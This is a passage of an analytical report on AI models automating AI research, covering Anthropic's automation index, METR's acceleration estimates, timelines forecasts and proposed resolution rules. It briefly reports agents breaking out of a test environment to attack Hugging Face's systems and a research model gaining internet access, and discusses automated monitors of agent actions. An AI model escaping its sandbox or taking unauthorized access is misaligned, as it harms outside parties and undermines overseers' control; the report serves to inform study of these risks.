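Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring is probably easier for them because a healthy run looks much like earlier healthy runs, and a false alarm does little harm. Serving code has to be correct and fast, and it has to work within a large existing system. The Luna job, in which Sol launched a run and watched over it, was closer to monitoring.

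Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, gives an example of such operational work. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. All this took about two hours, rather than the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

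Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic grouped tasks by difficulty instead of length and used a Claude model to judge whether each session had succeeded without corrections.

Neither company's success rates show much about planning. Kahn notes that high-level research planning is a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers hand to agents.

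### Anthropic's automation index

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its model research and development Claude does. The index rates work on a scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic took from Epoch AI and applied to its own records. Epoch AI had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and estimated how far current systems automate each one.

At level 0, AI plays no part in the work. At the middle levels, it assists people or collaborates with them, and collaboration means doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

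ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reported that by August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured. The share had been below 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it did large parts of nearly two thirds without leading. None of the work reached level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic built the index:

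1. The company took a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

Anthropic's model therefore rated its own share of Anthropic's work. Even an unbiased rater would have trouble with such records, because agents log everything they do in detail, while a researcher who decides to abandon an idea may leave no record of it. An index built from documents could miss some of the human work, including decisions about what to abandon, which are among its most important parts.

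Any single percentage also depends on how much each kind of work counts. Consider an invented laboratory in which AI leads only the first of four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks a month | Hours a month | Does AI lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed jobs | 700 | 300 | Yes |
| Running evaluations | 200 | 200 | No |
| Designing experiments | 90 | 300 | No |
| Planning the next model | 10 | 200 | No |

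AI leads 25% of this laboratory's work if each kind of work is weighted equally, 30% if work is weighted by hours, and 70% if it is weighted by number of tasks. Planning the next model makes up no more than a quarter of the total under any of these weightings, although a mistake in planning could waste all the other work. Claude's share of the work could therefore be 26% even if it made a much smaller share of the decisions that determine how good the next model will be.

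The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to dismiss, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. It may still exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because a task counts as led only once it meets a threshold. If Claude needed three corrections on a typical task in February and one in May, the index could have shown no change. It would then have jumped once Claude needed none.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, and at that scale "under human supervision" can also mean several things. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions that month before the agents could act on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. People see about 50 of these, chosen by priority, according to IT之家. The researchers who assign the tasks presumably look at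 the results, but other models do nearly all the checking of individual actions.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's June essay has more direct evidence on judgement. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session had ended, then judged whether the proposal or the researcher's own next step was better.

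Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic picked the moments in this test because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the models only had to beat a step already known to be a detour. The figures therefore don't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. A footnote reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

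The two results can be combined. Let *w* be the share of moments when the researcher's choice is weak, and suppose that all other choices are strong. If the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, the share of all moments at which it has the better idea is

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*).

If researchers choose badly a quarter of the time, the result is 31%. It passes 50% only when *w* is above about 68%, so the model would be right more often than researchers only if they chose badly at more than two thirds of these moments. Many real choices are neither weak nor strong, and the essay has no figures for those.

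The improvement from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. A model that often spots a detour could save a researcher days even if its suggestions are worse on average, as long as the researcher can tell which ones to accept. The results are from models released by April. Six months later, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the recruited experts in TasteVal, although that test measured the choice of experiments on eight set tasks rather than judgement in everyday research.

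### From more work to faster progress

If models do more of the work, a company should be able to improve its models faster. At Anthropic, the reported gain is smaller on measures that are closer to actual progress.

| What was measured at Anthropic | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer merges per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, by researchers' own estimates, March 2026 | About 4 times as much |
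| Pace of model improvement on well-defined tasks, autumn 2026 | About 2 times as fast |

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for quality. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR (2026) has criticised the company's use of such surveys.

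The twofold figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

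That last estimate implies a smaller effect than the headline suggests. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 units a year without AI. AI assistance therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

METR's estimate of the acceleration is highly uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3, measured against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks where training by models works best.

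Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. This makes it harder to weigh a disagreement between the two. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

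An eightfold increase in code may not produce eightfold progress. Anthropic's staff now have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue, and code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change. According to a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

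### Evidence from other companies

OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, so their figures can't show which has automated more. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish regular figures using a shared public method. For now, CSET says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A company can choose which results to release and when, and both OpenAI and Anthropic benefit commercially when people believe their models can do research.

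In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. The company gave unusually concrete figures for its effect on training. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%, so that code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. The result predates most of the agents discussed here, so it is a poor guide to what the company hands to its models now. But it does show a model improving the training of its own family at full scale, on code that people chose and with measured running time as the external check.

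Chinese developers' technical reports contain much more detail about how models teach other models than about how models manage training. Specialist teacher models supervise much of the training at Xiaomi and DeepSeek, for example, but their use doesn't show how many of the decisions behind the training recipes came from agents.

### The decisions people keep

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar accounts of the work people still do. According to OpenAI's September report, its staff choose the research agenda, pick the findings worth following up and make the final decisions on expanding, pausing or releasing a system. According to Anthropic's essay, people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, judging which findings to believe and knowing when to give up on an approach. Anthropic estimates that this direction-setting makes up a single-digit percentage of the work.

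Such a small share of the labour can include most of the important decisions. In the Luna case, Sol picked GPUs for one job, but someone else had decided that OpenAI should have a small model and how much computing to use on it. Sol also checked that the run was working, which is different from deciding whether Luna was good and safe enough to release. Neither company's frontier training is model-led yet by the definition used here, although Claude may already lead a quarter of the individual tasks.

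People have also used their power to stop training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response.

A researcher can have the final say over a decision without being able to make it well. Suppose an agent runs 40 experiments overnight and recommends one of three data mixtures in the morning. The researcher who approves it formally makes the choice, but the agent decided which mixtures to try and which results to put in the summary. If the researcher accepts nearly every recommendation without looking at the experiments, the agent is making the decision in practice. To find out whether its researchers or its agents are making the decisions, a company would have to record how often its researchers overrule an agent and whether they were right to.

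## The forecasts, and the reasons to expect a slower course

People still make the main decisions in frontier training, so the expectation that models will take over rests on forecasts. The best known is Jack Clark's in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He gives a 60% or greater chance that an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement will exist by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that one will exist by the end of 2027. He expects a proof of concept within a year or two, but below the frontier, because frontier models cost far more and need many people's work. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, he thinks that would mean current methods have a basic flaw that people will have to fix.

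Clark forecasts different events in his essay and his Axios interview. In the essay, the system only has to be capable of building a successor. In the interview, *Intelligence explosion*, he imagines telling a system to make a better version of itself, and says it will more likely than not succeed by the same date. A successor no better than its trainer would satisfy only the essay's wording.

### Ability, use and first place

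Other forecasts cover related events. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt gives odds on the full automation of AI research and development. Thomas Kwa models nearly full automation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A play-money market on Manifold, *Most improvements in best AI systems direct result of the prior generation*, takes bets on whether the previous generation of AI will be the main reason the next one is better.

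| Forecast | Event | Probability and date | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its successor without people | 30% by end of 2027, at least 60% by end of 2028 | Ability |
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | Ability |
| METR, February 2026 | AI can do over 99% of that work | 50% by 2032 | Ability |
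| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo), early 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 | Ability at coding |
| Manifold market, December 2025 | Older models are the main reason the best systems improve | 41% by January 2027, 66% by January 2030 | Actual use |

Clark and Greenblatt published within about a month of each other, yet Clark's probability for a very similar event is twice Greenblatt's. Greenblatt had recently doubled his figure from around 15%, and he calls his guesses unstable. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, without giving a probability.

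The Manifold figures are weak evidence, partly because only three people had traded. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning also both count towards "yes" if the improvement is significant, so the market could resolve "yes" because of ordinary model supervision, even if people made every decision.

Forecasts of which model will rank first usually don't cover how it was trained. Good Judgment Open asked which organization's large language model would lead LMArena's text ranking on November 13, 2026. Around the start of the year, its forecasters gave Google a 41% chance, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 13%. No forecast known as of early December gives a probability that a model-led system will become the best in the world.

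Clark's 60% is not an estimate of that missing number. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the ability arrives by the end of 2028, a 70% chance that a company with the ability then uses it for its main model, and a 50% chance that this model takes first place. The chance of all three is 21%. The 70% and 50% are invented, and the 50% could be far too low, because if every leading company trained its models this way, whichever model came first would be model-led.

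Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI. On one question, about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them.

### Clark's case: research is mostly engineering

Clark argues that AI usually advances when people take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks and fix it. Inventions like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. The rest is engineering, which models are rapidly learning to do, so they could advance AI without radical new ideas, although more slowly than with them.

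His evidence is a collection of benchmark trends. On SWE-Bench, the software-repair test, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. METR tracks the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. That length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

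These tasks all have results that a program can check, and Clark admits that creativity is the gap in his case, which is why he gives 2027 only half the probability he gives 2028. In May he cited a project in which a Gemini model tackled around 700 mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians found mildly interesting. OpenAI's October manuscripts and the VP ≠ VNP proofs have since made that example out of date, but they strengthen his case only for work that a proof checker can judge.

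The AI Futures Project extrapolates more formally. In its mid-2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. He equated the Automated Coder with a 20-fold speed-up. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the gain doubled every eight months instead, the date would be mid-2029.

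The group got similar dates by extrapolating task length and AI companies' revenue. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. One of them lowered the full model's 70% for January 2030 to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. By the group's own grading, progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025.

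### Lambert's frictions

Nathan Lambert agrees that models will take over much of the engineering. But in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive, because friction will grow as companies add more agents and computing power.

One source of friction is that agents can automate only research that is too narrow. They are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making other skills worse. He also recalls that AutoML, which automated the search for network designs and settings, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job.

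Evidence since March has narrowed this objection but not removed it. Agents now score much higher on PostTrainBench, and in TasteVal a model chose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts. But agents on PostTrainBench improve one score at a time, which is the kind of work Lambert expected them to master. Sol produced a general model when it post-trained Luna, though from a configuration that mostly existed already. The comparison with AutoML is also limited, because AutoML programs generally searched among options that people had defined, whereas an agent can read the log of a failed run and write new code.

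Lambert worries most that parallel agents repeat one another, since copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions. Somebody has to give them different tasks. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

Economists describe this effect with an exponent λ below 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the rate of progress depends on research output raised to the power λ. A hundred times as much parallel research would make progress ten times as fast if λ were 0.5, but only about three times as fast if λ were 0.25.

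A model, rather than a person, could assign the tasks, and Clark notes that coding products already let one agent supervise several others. Lambert expects the supervising models to run into the same limit. The known facts about Anthropic are consistent with steeply diminishing returns. The company had about 30,000 agents working in August, but METR's central estimate for the autumn was that models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The comparison is rough because nobody has published how much human work those agents were equivalent to.

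People still allocate the resources, and Lambert considers this remaining friction minor but permanent. Agents' current optimisations cost under $1 million a day, and he doubts any company would let them run end-to-end experiments with billions of dollars of computing without people involved.

However, companies have moved some resources to agents quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth doesn't show that agents decide which models to train with the rest of the computing.

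Clark and Lambert could both be right. A model might build its successor unaided in 2028, and that successor might be no bigger an improvement than today's new releases.

### What Amdahl's law allows

Lambert illustrates his point about parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that also applies to partial automation. If a share *f* of the time a job takes becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

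1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Even if the automated share takes no time at all, the rest remains, and the limit is 1 / (1 − *f*).

| Share of the time automated | Whole job, if that share goes 10 times as fast | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31 times as fast | 1.35 times as fast |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured work in August. Even if that 26% had taken no time, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, well short of METR's estimate of about 2. Claude's help with work it doesn't lead could make up the difference. For example, if the 26% took no time, another 64% went 1.5 times as fast and the last 10% stayed the same, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

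These calculations treat shares of work as shares of time, which they may not be. Suppose an experiment takes two days to write, five days to run and one day to interpret. Agents that did all the human work instantly would automate 100% of the labour but cut the total only from eight days to five, which is 1.6 times as fast. If agents instead wrote a report that a researcher used to write while the experiment ran, the experiment would finish no sooner. Companies may also run five experiments where they used to run one, because each takes less labour, and the formula for a fixed job doesn't include the extra results.

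Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating a given share of the work, but that limit rises steeply as the share approaches 100%. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum speedup from 10-fold to 100-fold. Kwa's model for METR uses this formula and keeps automation below 100%, yet it predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, because the automated share and the supply of computing both keep growing. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on its exact dates.

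The disagreement is therefore about whether the human share keeps shrinking. Experts at CSET's workshop thought that automating some tasks might speed up the automation of the rest, or that automation might stall at tasks such as devising whole research programmes. A third possibility was that people might keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, in which case research could go very fast with people still central to it. The participants reached no consensus, and CSET warns that new data may not produce one, because when models struggle with a task, one side sees a lasting bottleneck and the other sees a problem that will soon be fixed.

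### The computing bottleneck

Experiments need computing as well as labour. In Kwa's model, research output depends on labour raised to a power well under one half. With a power of 0.25, ten times the effective labour on the same computers produces only about 1.8 times the research (10^0.25).

That result depends on how far good thinking can replace computing. A team might be able to think harder and run fewer experiments, or every idea might need a test that uses a lot of computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

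The table shows why σ matters so much. It uses their formula for research effort, with labour and computing given equal weight for illustration.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour and the same computing |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | No change |

Whitfill and Wu got both extremes from the same 27 yearly observations. When they counted raw computing, σ was 2.58, so labour could replace much of the computing. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the first estimate, software alone could drive an explosion if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Under the second, ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improve, so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion.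 Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

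Companies could get around the bottleneck by running small experiments. If results at a thousandth of the frontier's size carried over reliably, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their conclusion. To change it, models would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. TasteVal suggests that models are quickly learning to get more from each experiment. But the training method that Anthropic's agents found on small models did not carry over to a production model.

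A shortage of computing power would slow human researchers as well as AI ones. It is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion in AI progress, but a weaker reason to doubt that the best model of a given year could be trained mainly by another model.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up with no extra people or computing. They multiply three quantities:

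1. how much faster algorithms improve, in the long run, when research effort grows faster (they use 1, because both have recently tripled each year)
2. how much research effort rises when models gain one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index (call this *r*)
3. how many points models gain for a given proportional improvement in algorithms (about 6.5, in units of the natural logarithm).

Progress is self-reinforcing if 1 × *r* × 6.5 is greater than 1. This requires *r* to exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

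To estimate how close AI is to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave no speed-up and used Anthropic employees' estimate of a fourfold speed-up for the later one. That gives a return of ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. If the true speed-up was only twofold, the return is about 4%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up over those 16 points. But the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

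This threshold is separate from Clark's event. A model could do all the research without people while progress slowed, because each new idea was harder to find than the last. In August 2025, METR asked an expert panel to forecast the pace of progress. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate nearly all the evidence from 2026.

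Cunningham and colleagues think any acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They take automated AI research seriously, but expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

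Progress on checkable work could still help with open-ended work. For example, an agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Even without such a discovery, faster progress on checkable work alone could be enough for first place on an index, because benchmarks need answers that somebody can grade. It would do less to improve a model's judgement about which research to pursue.

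### Errors that compound

Clark worries that alignment errors could compound over long chains of models. If a method for keeping models aligned with their developers' intentions is 99.9% accurate, and each generation builds the next, accuracy falls to 0.999^*n* after *n* generations. That is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

The arithmetic is right if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. But if each generation adds 0.1 percentage points of error and developers then remove a tenth of the accumulated error, the total levels off at 0.9 points. Training every generation on the same written principles, instead of on its predecessor's interpretation of them, should help for much the same reason that keeping the original human text limits model collapse.

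Errors could also build up faster than in Clark's calculation. A model that checks its successor may miss faults they share, and a more capable successor may be harder to check. If the error rate started at 0.1% and doubled every ten generations, accuracy after 50 generations would be 73%.

At the present pace of one new model every two months, fifty generations would take more than eight years, and only about a dozen would pass before the end of 2028. If each generation keeps 99.9%, 98.8% remains after a dozen. The problem becomes urgent only if models start replacing one another much faster, which would also leave people less time to find the errors.

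### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these forecasts don't account for people deliberately slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first was partial, so they hardly affect a forecast for 2028. They could matter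 more to which model ranks first, since Claude Opus 5.5 held first place for only about two weeks.

A longer slowdown would probably need rivals to agree, because a company that stopped alone would expect the others to overtake it. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, with a credible way to confirm that each laboratory had slowed. It offered treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call was genuine and gives a slowdown "zero chance". The call came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, which made some researchers more suspicious of its motives.

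ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that several AI leaders had joined a call to slow down by September. OpenAI wrote that month that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily a goal to pursue, and that whether to pursue it should depend on keeping human control and on democratic choices. Elon Musk had sounded more enthusiastic in March, when he said that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models.

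Restraint can also come from outside the industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If showing that an algorithm is better keeps requiring larger experiments, a shortage of data centres would slow AI researchers even at companies that did not intend to pause.

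## What would count as evidence

The claim that a model trained mainly by another model could become the best in the world is hard to disprove, because "could" sets no deadline and "mainly" and "best" each have several meanings. Forecasting sites avoid this problem by writing a resolution rule in advance that states exactly what has to happen for the answer to be yes.

### A resolution rule

For this claim, the rule could be:

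*By the end of 2028, a publicly available model holds sole first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 30 days in a row, and other models made more than half of the high-stakes decisions in its training.*

The deadline matches Clark's forecast. The rule tests whether a model makes the training decisions, because that defines model-led training. An assessor should also report whether a model provides the training signal and does the labour, since a company might hand over one of these three roles to a model without the others.

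| Measure | Threshold for "mainly" | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | More than 50% from models | Targets and grades, weighted by the computing spent on them |
| Labour | More than 50% by models | Hours a skilled person would have needed for the finished work |
| Decisions | More than 50% by models | Choices on a list that the developer writes before training starts |

Unlike OpenAI's agent-workdays, the labour measure gives no credit for time spent on failed approaches.

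The developer has to list the decisions in advance, or it could pick the ones that give the answer it wants. CSET's examples of what research scientists do suggest some entries: prioritising research ideas, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and allocating computing. The list should also include choosing the data mixture, choosing the graders and deciding when to stop training. It should leave out whether to build the model, how much to spend in total and whether to release it, because a company may keep those choices for people however good its models become. The list should cover pre-training as well as later stages. Otherwise, an agent that spent ten hours fine-tuning somebody else's model would count as its main trainer.

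People and models will share many decisions. Suppose models make 18 of 40 listed decisions alone and people make 12 alone. In the other 10, a person studies the evidence and then accepts a model's recommendation. The models' share is 45% if those 10 count as human decisions, 57.5% if each counts as half, and 70% if they count as model decisions. Counting each as half seems fairest. If a person accepts a recommendation without looking at the evidence, the decision should count fully as the model's.

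Thirty days is long enough to exclude a lead as brief as Claude Opus 5.5's. Relying on one index is a simplification, but the question would remain unsettled if people could choose the index afterwards.

The rule covers only public models. To show that a student had also surpassed an unreleased trainer, the developer would have to publish the trainer's score on the same index. If a developer keeps its decision records secret, the answer is "unknown" rather than "no".

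### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence a company could offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | That a model did some part of the work | The company chooses what to mention |
| Usage counts | How much staff use models | Hours and tokens don't measure results |
| Staff surveys | How much staff think models help | People judge this badly |
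| Decision logs | Who made each choice | Human approval may be a formality |
| Removal tests | What the developer loses without the model trainer | Staff may no longer work well without it |
| Matched trials | Whether a model-led team gets better results than a human-led one | Nobody can afford to repeat them at the frontier |

Announcements can make a training job look much closer to model-led training than it was, as happened with Luna. The Decoder's original article on OpenAI's presentation did not mention that most of the training configuration already existed. The site added this after an OpenAI employee explained it.

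Usage counts are more systematic, but they are weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because decisions take few words. In its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code to test some data mixtures and only a dozen tokens to choose one.

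OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

### What staff believe

In an early 2025 trial, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their own tasks. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points.

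AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but surveys still rely on the same kind of judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. Value is the better measure for a company that wants to know whether models improve its next model, and METR recommends prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work when choosing whom to survey.

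Even the value figures seem too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

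Anthropic relied on a much smaller survey for its February 2026 Risk Report. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Based largely on their answers, the company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

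METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that conclusion but calls the evidence for it inadequate. The lowest answer the 16 employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none thought the model met the threshold.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then asked them to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed the result down, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct the report. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of ability.

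METR agreed that the risk was very low, relying mainly on outside evidence, including its own tests. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR's review was not fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. Those changes would give a better estimate of whether Claude could replace a junior researcher, but they would not show who trained Claude, because the question is about what the model could do rather than what it did. METR also says that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction.

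### Fourteen measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would rely less on general impressions. Five come from experiments:

- AI's scores on research tasks
- comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on such tasks
- tests of whether a company's oversight catches deliberate sabotage
- tests for misaligned behaviour
- yearly falls in the computing needed to reach a given score.

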